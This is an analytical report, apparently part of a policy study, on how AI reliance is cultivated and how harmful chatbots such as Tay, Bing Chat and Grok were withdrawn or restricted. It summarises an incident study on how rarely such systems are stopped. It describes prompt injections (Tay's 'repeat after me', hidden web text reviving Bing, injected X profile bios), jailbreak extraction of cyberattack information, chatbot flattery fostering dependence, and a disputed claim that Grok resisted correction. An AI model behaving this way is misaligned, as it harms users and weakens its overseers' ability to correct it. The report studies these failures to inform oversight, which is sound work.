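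It is hard to decide what a cap on reliance should measure. A cap on average reliance would allow someone to follow an assistant's medical advice every time, as long as they ignored its advice on enough other subjects. Separate caps for health, money and relationships would protect people better, but each would need its own measurement.

### Does reliance raise approval?

The adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance depends on two assumptions about approval. If reliance did not raise approval, the threshold would be 1 and no adviser would be patient enough to cultivate it. The threshold would be 0, and every adviser would cultivate reliance, if doing so did not require giving up any approval.

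Some evidence supports the claim that reliance raises approval. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is only a correlation, though, and a conversation can have that potential even if the user doesn't rely on the AI.

Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday to versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had been adjusted to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. Participants initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same month, people grew sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Attachment and liking rose together in 45% of participants, but 23% became more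 attached while liking the AI less. A developer that watched only ratings would mistake the second group's falling scores for fading influence. If the developer instead rewarded the system for return visits, the incentive to cultivate attachment could remain even as ratings fell.

The assumption that cultivating reliance lowers approval looks even weaker. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. If flattery builds reliance and wins approval immediately, c is negative. Cultivating reliance then benefits even an adviser with no interest in the future, so even frequent resets don't remove the incentive.

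Oberman claims that the length of the relationship separates safe deployments from unsafe ones. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions, which corresponds to very low patience. On Oberman's assumptions, such training should not produce any cultivation, but the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, suggests that it can. Shorter sessions may still limit how much reliance builds up, but developers also need to stop rewarding flattery within each session.

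### Can people use advice without obeying it?

A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman's model excludes this because people in it either follow the message or act as if they had never read it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett make a related distinction between being convinced by an AI's reasons and simply deferring to it. According to a summary by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in that research rarely adopted advice that came with bad justifications.

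Reading an AI's reasons may not protect people much on subjects they know little about. Jones and colleagues found that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage over one arguing for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident of their own answer.

Oberman proves that a person who can use the content of the messages can get at least as much as the model predicts, so the paper's figures may overstate that person's loss. It is not yet known whether their position steadily worsens as reliance rises.

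## Chatbots withdrawn or restricted from 2016 to 2023

When filters and updates are not enough, a developer can take the whole system offline. Microsoft did this with its chatbot Tay in 2016, about 16 hours after launch. Over the next seven years, other companies' chatbots insulted, misinformed or frightened people, but not all of the companies withdrew them.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, as an experiment in casual conversation. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft wanted it to improve by talking to people. Most of its replies were public posts that anyone could read. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), it quickly gained more than 50,000 followers.

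Users soon discovered that Tay would post whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found, from a search of the account, that many of its nastiest posts were copied this way. Removing the function would not have solved the whole problem. In an ordinary chat, Tay told one user that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. It also called feminism a "cancer" but posted "i love feminism now" as well, so it was not promoting a consistent view.

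The technology analyst Azeem Azhar argued that Microsoft should have made Tay refuse certain words, such as "Holocaust", or answer them with a stock reply. Microsoft had prepared safe answers, but for far too few subjects. One of them was Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014.

Twitter users and journalists noticed Tay's offensive posts within hours and shared screenshots. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reports that Microsoft deleted many of the posts and blocked some of the people who had provoked them. Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Microsoft ran both the bot and its account, so it could stop Tay without Twitter's help. Two days after the launch, Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

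Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay five days later while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Each post mentioned Tay's own username, so the posts appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took the bot offline again and made the account private. It never relaunched Tay, although the social network Gab later gave one of its chatbots the same name and picture.

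### The cost of delay

Tay posted more than 96,000 times in about 16 hours, or roughly 6,000 times an hour. Most of these posts were probably harmless. The last column below is based on 1% of them being offensive, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Microsoft stops Tay after | Posts already published | Offensive posts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6,000 | 60 |
| 4 hours | 24,000 | 240 |
| 16 hours | 96,000 | 960 |

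Stopping Tay after four hours would have prevented three quarters of its posts if it posted at a constant rate, and more if it sped up as it gained followers. If its rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have published only 375 posts in the first hour and 6,000 in the first four. The abuse also took time to spread, so the early posts were probably milder than the later ones.

The delay includes the time to notice a problem as well as the time to act on it. If a company takes four hours to realize that it should switch off a bot, the bot will have published 24,000 posts by then, even if switching it off takes only a minute.

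Microsoft could have avoided the delay by approving each post before publication. Tay produced 6,000 posts an hour, or 100 a minute. A reviewer spending five seconds on each post could check 12 a minute, so nine reviewers working at once could have kept up. Nine reviewers is a lot for an experiment, but Microsoft could have afforded them for a day. Alternatively, it could have made Tay post more slowly.

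Deleting posts afterwards is a poor substitute. The Verge's article quotes several that Microsoft had already removed, and anyone can still read them there.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old university student, and the company had developed it from billions of messages between couples on the Korean app KakaoTalk. The Korea Times (2021) reports that Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers.

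Lee Luda told users it hated lesbians and made hateful remarks about Black, transgender and disabled people. Unlike Tay's posts, these remarks appeared in private chats, and outsiders learned of them through screenshots that users shared. PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started ‘really hating’ lesbians* (2021) describes some of the screenshots. Scatter Lab at first defended its chatbot, and its chief executive predicted in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) that the behaviour would improve.

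On January 11, 2021, the Korea AI Ethics Association called for the service's immediate suspension. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Scatter Lab suspended it the same day, 19 days after the launch. *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe* (Lee, 2021) reports that, two days later, South Korea's privacy regulator began investigating whether the company had broken privacy law, amid suspicions that it had collected the couples' messages unlawfully. Making the chatbot's replies less offensive would not have resolved this legal problem. Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in 2022 on its own app, Nutty.

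### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a website for adults in the United States. Within days it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and giving seemingly uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden was president, according to *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022). Meta kept the chatbot online. It had warned that the chatbot might be offensive, and users had to accept this and agree not to deliberately provoke offensive responses.

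In Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), research director Joelle Pineau called some of the chatbot's responses painful but argued that researchers need public demonstrations to build better systems. Users who gave feedback on 260,000 of its messages flagged 0.11%, or about 290, as inappropriate. A chatbot that posted as often as Tay, at the same rate of inappropriate messages, would have put six or seven of them on Twitter every hour. The count also leaves out offensive replies that users enjoyed and so did not flag.

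Meta ran the demonstration to collect conversations, and even the bad ones were useful to it. Closing the site in its first week would have ended that collection. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues used data from the demonstration to train an updated version of the chatbot and published more than six million lines of conversation for other researchers.

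Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica online on November 15, 2022, and later withdrew it. Galactica was a language model trained on 48 million scientific articles, and Meta said it could summarize research and solve equations. Scientists tried it on subjects they knew. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* reports that Galactica attributed invented papers to real researchers and that its filters returned nothing for searches such as "AIDS" and "racism". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its answers were wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative".

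Meta took the demonstration website down on November 17 and never restored it, but still offered the models to researchers. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code.

The sites' warnings may explain why Meta kept one and closed the other. People can enjoy a chatbot after reading that it sometimes talks nonsense, but the same warning defeats the purpose of a tool for summarizing science. Money doesn't explain the difference, since neither site was a commercial product.

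### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama, created by a programmer who goes by Vedal, is an animated character that plays video games on the streaming platform Twitch and talks to viewers. An AI system supplies its words. During a stream on December 28, 2022, a viewer asked about the Holocaust and Neuro-sama replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it". Twitch's rules forbid denying a genocide (Anime News Network, 2023).

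Two weeks after that remark, Twitch banned the channel for two weeks, citing hateful conduct. The remark may have been the reason, but Vedal was unsure and planned to appeal, according to Kotaku Australia's *AI VTuber banned for hateful conduct now undistinguishable from real Twitch stars* (2023).

Neuro-sama's ban from Twitch was the only one of these cases in which a platform closed the channel. Twitch could remove the account but not change the system behind it, so any improvement was up to Vedal, who told fans that the ban gave him time for upgrades. The channel returned when the ban ended. Automaton's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama is back from its Twitch ban* notes that Neuro-sama's risky remarks had contributed to its popularity. Making it too polite could therefore have made it less popular, but Twitch's threat of another ban gave Vedal a reason to do it anyway.

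### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. The chatbot turned hostile towards some of them. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that it compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In a two-hour chat a week after the launch, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

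Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*). But Microsoft had already tested a version outside the lab, in India. In November 2022 someone posted on the company's support forum an apparent exchange in which that version called the user "irrelevant and doomed".

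The conversation that the model takes into account gets longer with each exchange. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. It thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A hostile or romantic exchange could then become more intense as it continued.

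On February 17, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited conversations with Bing's chatbot to five turns (a question and a reply each) and set a daily limit of 50 turns. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Bing also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

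Many users asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that they had reached 30 and 300 by June 1. Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so it must have been relying on other safeguards or accepting more risk. Under all three pairs of limits, a user could have ten full-length conversations a day. The limits interrupted conversations that were going wrong but did much less to reduce the time someone could spend with Bing.

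Despite the restrictions, some users could bring back the old persona with special prompts or with hidden text on a web page that Bing read.

Microsoft had technical grounds for restricting Bing rather than withdrawing it. The worst behaviour occurred mostly in long conversations, which most people did not need, whereas Tay had been offensive in single replies. Bing also had a limited group of testers, and its replies did not go straight onto a public feed.

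Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake. Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions* quotes a Microsoft executive telling investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2 billion revenue opportunity. Withdrawing Bing would therefore have cost Microsoft far more than withdrawing Tay, a research experiment. This doesn't prove that money decided the matter, since the technical case for a limit was reasonable.

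### What made withdrawal quick

| System | Channel | Who objected | What closed, and when | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public posts on Twitter | Users and journalists | The bot, about 16 hours after launch | Briefly, by accident |
| Lee Luda | Private chats on Facebook Messenger | Users and an ethics association | The service, 19 days after launch | In 2022, on another app |
| BlenderBot 3 | Chats on Meta's website | Users and journalists | Nothing | Stayed up |
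| Galactica | Meta's website | Scientists | The demonstration, 2 days after launch | None |
| Neuro-sama | Live streams on Twitch | Twitch | The channel, 2 weeks after its best-known remark | After 2 weeks |
| Bing Chat | Private chats in Bing | Testers and journalists | Long conversations, 10 days after launch | Limits eased within a week |

Chatbots seem to be shut down sooner when their output is public. Everyone could see Tay's worst posts, while Lee Luda could insult people for longer because each user saw only their own chat. Galactica's answers weren't automatically public either, but its users included scientists who could recognize the errors and report them to large audiences of colleagues. Public output also causes more harm before a shutdown, so Tay may have done more damage in its 16 hours than a private chatbot would have done in the same time.

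Tay and Galactica were easier to withdraw because they were free experiments and no customer had built a business on them. A company can close such a product quickly, without first working out whether the complaints are typical. Low stakes did not guarantee withdrawal, however, as BlenderBot 3 shows.

Obvious offence mattered most in the cases other than Galactica. People could tell without a study that Tay's posts about Hitler were unacceptable. Average ratings would have been a much weaker warning, since Microsoft reported that 71% of Bing's testers gave its AI-powered answers a thumbs-up in the first week.

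These six cases became well known through complaints, so they cannot establish how often developers catch harmful chatbots. They are especially weak evidence about influence that people like. *NYT's Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2023) quotes Roose writing afterwards that he feared such technology "will learn how to influence human users". Roose published his conversation because Bing's declaration of love disturbed him. Someone who welcomed it would have had no reason to complain, and might have joined the users asking Microsoft for longer chats.

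## Grok on X, where one company is developer and platform

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and bought X, the platform on which Grok posts. By March 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX owned both xAI and X, as Stempel reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* (2026). Twitch, by contrast, had no stake in Neuro-sama when it banned the channel.

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask something like "is this accurate?" Grok often answers with a short public post, so strangers see its mistakes, as they saw Tay's. xAI controls the model's weights, its system prompt and the code that passes posts to the model and publishes the answers. Through X, it can also delete a reply or suspend a user who provokes one. xAI can therefore fix a fault without anyone else's cooperation, but if it doesn't want to, no separate platform can remove Grok's account.

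### Two prompt edits in early 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and got it to show its reasoning, which revealed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes an xAI engineer who blamed an employee for the edit, said Musk had no part in it, and said xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. Such an edit is hard to notice because it only makes Grok leave something out. Users who never asked that question, or never looked at the reasoning, would have seen nothing wrong.

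The next edit had an obvious effect. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence, in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok discussed violence against white farmers and didn't mention baseball.

xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin (2025) reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process and that the company did not name the person responsible. On this account, the model itself had not changed at all. Users exposed the problem and xAI corrected it, without any order from a regulator.

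xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to IT-Online, it invited the public to comment on every change. It left another question open. Around the same time, Grok had said it was "skeptical" that Nazi Germany killed six million Jews, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was behind that answer.

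### Did Grok resist correction?

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law can halt dangerous technology, instead interprets the "white genocide" episode as a case of an AI system resisting attempts to stop it. Perez describes Grok as having resisted its operators' first attempts at correction. Of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analysed, only one other counts as such resistance, that of a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

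If xAI's account is right, Grok was following its instructions, not resisting them. The evidence fits that account better, because the trouble started suddenly and concerned one subject, as one would expect if somebody had added a line to the prompt. To show resistance, Perez would need evidence that Grok kept returning to the subject after xAI removed the line, and that the model caused this rather than a failed fix.

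xAI is not a neutral witness, of course. It had an interest in blaming one unnamed employee. But the explanation was also embarrassing, since it meant that one person could alter Grok's answers to everyone on X before dawn without approval.

Perez also codes the incident as one where a stop was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority to carry out or compel it. That seems wrong by Perez's own definitions, which count a stop as available if some actor could activate it. xAI switched off Grok's replies in July, so it could have done so in May.

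### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Over the weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. By Tuesday, Fortune (2025) was reporting that Grok's answers appeared to have shifted to the right.

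xAI made a second change on Monday, July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code behind the reply bot accidentally brought old instructions back into use. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. A third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

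On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about a user's surname. Some users goaded it into going further, but it also produced Nazi references without prompting. xAI later tested the instructions by removing them one at a time, and concluded that they had made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and copy hateful views already in a thread.

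xAI said it noticed the bad replies that morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Even if its staff noticed nothing until noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours. Tay had also lasted about 16 hours, nine years earlier. The withdrawal came in stages: NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok stopped giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon but went on generating images for a while before those stopped too.

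Many of the offensive posts disappeared from X. The Grok account announced that xAI was removing them and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, but neither country could have shut Grok down worldwide. Users and journalists drew attention to the posts, but xAI decided to pause Grok and later to bring it back. The company apologized late on Friday, July 11.

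### Which instruction was to blame?

NPR connected the posts to the weekend's "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed on Tuesday. xAI blamed old instructions that were active from Monday night. The timing supports xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came after Monday night's change. The revised prompt also supports it, because it again encouraged politically incorrect claims, provided that Grok had empirical evidence for them, yet users soon complained that the fix had tamed Grok. But xAI had also rebuilt the code and said it was now blocking hate speech, so the tamer behaviour doesn't show which instructions caused the posts. The two sets of instructions may well have reinforced each other.

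Either way, the immediate cause was text given to the model, not a change to its weights. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. But the model's training also contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online data and do not precisely understand their prompts. An instruction to match the tone of an extremist's post is dangerous only if the model follows it. Deleting the instruction fixed this case, but training the model to refuse such instructions would also give some protection against the next bad one.

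The New York Times measured how much prompt edits changed Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder, xAI's changes had shifted its answers to the right on more than half of the test questions by July 11, especially on government and the economy. On social issues such as abortion and discrimination, its answers still leaned left. So within days, and at almost no cost, an owner can change many, though not all, of the answers a chatbot gives to millions of people.

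xAI had planned to release a new model, Grok 4, that same week, and did so on July 9. This did not get rid of "MechaHitler" either. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about the episode and gave that name, according to xAI's explanation in Willison (2025). The old model's posts had influenced the new one through other people's jokes, on websites where xAI could delete nothing. Asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree. xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, and said it intended to correct the habit of consulting Musk's posts in the model itself.

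### Sexualized images of real people

Grok's next crisis came from a feature that xAI released deliberately. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Users replied to photographs of women on X by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

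Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect", as Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories*. After the press reported that users were doing this to children, he warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

The immediate change was to the product, which made the tools available to many more people. The prompt contained no unauthorized line that could be deleted to fix the problem. People disagree about what the images reveal about the model. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. If so, the system was working much as its makers intended, and fixing it would mean removing something they had chosen to offer.

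Governments forced the first limits on the tools. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January 2026, other countries opened or widened investigations, and xAI responded by restricting the tools for non-paying users. This reduced the number of people who could make such images, and payment records may help police identify offenders, but paying customers could still make them.

On January 16, two days after opening an investigation, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexualized images of children (Axios, *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors*, 2026). A week later, a large bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to ask xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also asked it to let everyone on X decide whether Grok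 could edit their content (DC Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*). That last demand concerns the platform as much as the chatbot, and it makes sense because users can have Grok edit a photograph on X with a short reply.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a WIRED investigation that found explicit fakes still online. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found, so detection had again depended on outsiders. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualized pictures of a person even when the user said that the person had not consented.

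The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January. In October it disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. Regulators have to gather evidence and hear the company's side, so nine months is not unusual, but that is a very long wait for someone whose picture is circulating.

### The lawsuits

Baltimore sued xAI in March 2026 under its consumer protection law. Other plaintiffs have sued in Wisconsin and Tennessee, saying that Grok users made sexual images from their childhood photographs. In California, an abuse survivor alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of the abuse. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports xAI's reply that users, not the company, created the images.

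That defence would be stronger if xAI only hosted pictures that people had made elsewhere. Here the user types a request, but xAI's model makes the picture and xAI's platform publishes it. The user is still responsible for asking, and the courts have to decide whether the company is responsible as well.

In July xAI sued one of its users, arguing that its terms of service required him to cover what his victims' lawsuits cost the company. It told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. A company that runs both the chatbot and the accounts is well placed to trace offenders. However, one plaintiff alleges that out of thousands of images, xAI reported only the original photograph of her, and that it did not answer when police asked for the rest.

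Virginia and Oregon filed suits on November 23, and New Mexico sued on December 1, naming Musk personally as well as his companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) reports that the state accuses the companies of ignoring years of warnings. New Mexico also alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without users' consent. If that is true, X supplied some of Grok's training data and was also where Grok published images of the same users.

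The financial penalties may be modest. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The complaint mentions dozens of images of state residents. If a court counted 50 images as 50 violations, the total would be $250,000, which is trivial for SpaceX, although a court might count violations differently. The state's other requests could matter more. It wants the companies to give up their profits, and it wants a permanent ban on the practices it calls deceptive and unfair.

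### When users turned Grok against Musk

In August 2026, users got Grok to post a baseless accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime. They did it by exploiting the short biographies on their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only meant to read, so the users didn't need to change the weights or the system prompt.

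xAI had every reason to prevent this. It controlled the model, the code and the profiles, and the target was its own owner. The failure therefore had little to do with willingness. It resembles the July 2025 episode, when Grok copied extremist views from the threads it was answering. Connecting a chatbot closely to a social network lets it discuss what people are posting, but it also gives every user a chance to write part of its input.

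Musk's ownership has not reliably kept Grok from criticizing him either. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, describes it doing so publicly on X that November. Because this came after the edits of 2025, it is some evidence that an owner has far from complete control over what a chatbot says.

### What common ownership changed

xAI could act within hours when it wanted to. It paused Grok on the same day that it noticed the antisemitic posts, which came from a mistake it had no reason to keep. Image editing was a feature it had just released to everyone, and there xAI limited access while outsiders kept finding new abuses for months. Common ownership probably made the first response faster, because xAI did not have to persuade a separate platform to delete anything. In the second case it meant that no separate platform could act when xAI's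 own measures fell short.

Both responses were partial withdrawals. In July 2025 xAI shut off text replies for everyone, so it mattered little that Grok could still generate images for a few more hours. In January 2026 xAI left the harmful function running but let fewer people use it.

X removes other companies' bots, and if another company had made Grok, X could have suspended it until the developer fixed the image tool, as Twitch did with Neuro-sama. It might not have done so. Twitch took two weeks to act, and NPR notes that Musk had cut much of X's trust and safety staff after buying the platform. X would also still have gained traffic from Grok's popularity. But it would have had its own legal risk to consider and its own reputation to protect, and much less to lose by suspending another company's product.

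Governments had to provide the outside check instead. A national ban can take effect quickly but applies only in one country, and a lawsuit can bind the company but takes much longer. New Mexico was only beginning its case more than ten months after California's order.

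## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Microsoft and xAI each switched off a misbehaving chatbot within a day. That is unusual among AI systems whose harms become public. In 972 (80%) of the 1,213 reported incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system.

### What stopped the other 241

The incidents come from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 harms and near harms involving AI. Perez used 80 incidents to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules separately to the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled the models' disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance,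 and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 2.8% |
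| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Private decisions and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers account for 110 stops, or about 9% of incidents. The share rises to 12% if automatic cut-offs are included, on the generous assumption that developers built all of them. Some of these stops involved systems that don't talk, such as Uber's private decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Agencies and courts stopped 99 systems, almost as many as companies did.

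Systems that act on their own over several steps, such as robotaxis, were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that only return an output for someone to act on, such as ordinary chatbots. Perez treats this difference with caution because the two models often classified the same system's autonomy differently.

Many of the incidents would have been hard for any developer to end. The database contains a lot of deepfakes, for example. If someone makes a fake video with an AI tool and posts it, turning off the tool doesn't remove the video.

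### Unused stops and missing ones

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going, and found that all of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 incidents, someone had the means and the authority to stop the system but didn't use them. In another 506, a way to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make someone else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

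Perez cites COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, as an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky. This crash illustrates missing technology, since no system then existed that could have detected the danger in time.

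On these figures, the technical means to stop the system existed in 846 of the 972 incidents, or 87%. That total is more useful for judging developer control than the division between 340 and 506, because the line between those two groups is unclear. If a company can switch off its chatbot but no law obliges it to, one coder might call that an available stop that went unused and another might call it a lack of legal authority, though the company could have acted in either case. The two models split this way on 273 incidents.

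Informational harms, such as misinformation and defamation, are the closest to this subject. Among the informational incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 236 lacked legal authority and 50 lacked technology. The pattern reverses for physical harms, where 13 incidents lacked authority and 51 lacked technology. Eighteen of those 51 involved chatbots or other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A developer can always switch off a whole chatbot, so these cases presumably lacked a reliable way to recognize and end the one dangerous conversation. Developers have the same difficulty when they try to filter manipulation.

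### Testing the study

The 80% figure covers only reported incidents, so it doesn't measure the chance that a harmful AI system will keep running. If a developer rolled back nine bad updates before anyone outside noticed and the tenth made the news, the database would contain only the tenth, and the developer would appear to have failed every time. But the database also leaves out harms that nobody reports, such as a user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, and the systems causing those harms may be even less likely to be stopped.

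Perez's definition of a stop is also strict. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. A single false or reckless answer can do all its damage in seconds, so the same rule excludes a developer's fix a week later, even if it protects millions of other users. The study is therefore a better measure of how often someone interrupts a harm than of how often developers correct their systems.

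The two models agreed only moderately. Their labels for what stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but much of that agreement can come from chance when most incidents belong in one category. Two coders who each labelled 80% of the incidents "no stop" at random would agree on that label 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and only 0.32 for whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

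The no-stop rate holds up reasonably well despite this. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, it was 83%.

The finding that authority was missing more often than technology is much weaker. Perez's rules automatically classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Perez argued that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, authority would be missing in 257 of 632 cases, or 41%, which is no longer a majority. Many of them arguably should be reclassified, since Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears. The rule also applied to some cases in which a company's own system had published the content, including posts by Grok that xAI could have stopped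 itself.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about Fable with senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model. Officials also worried about unauthorized access from China.

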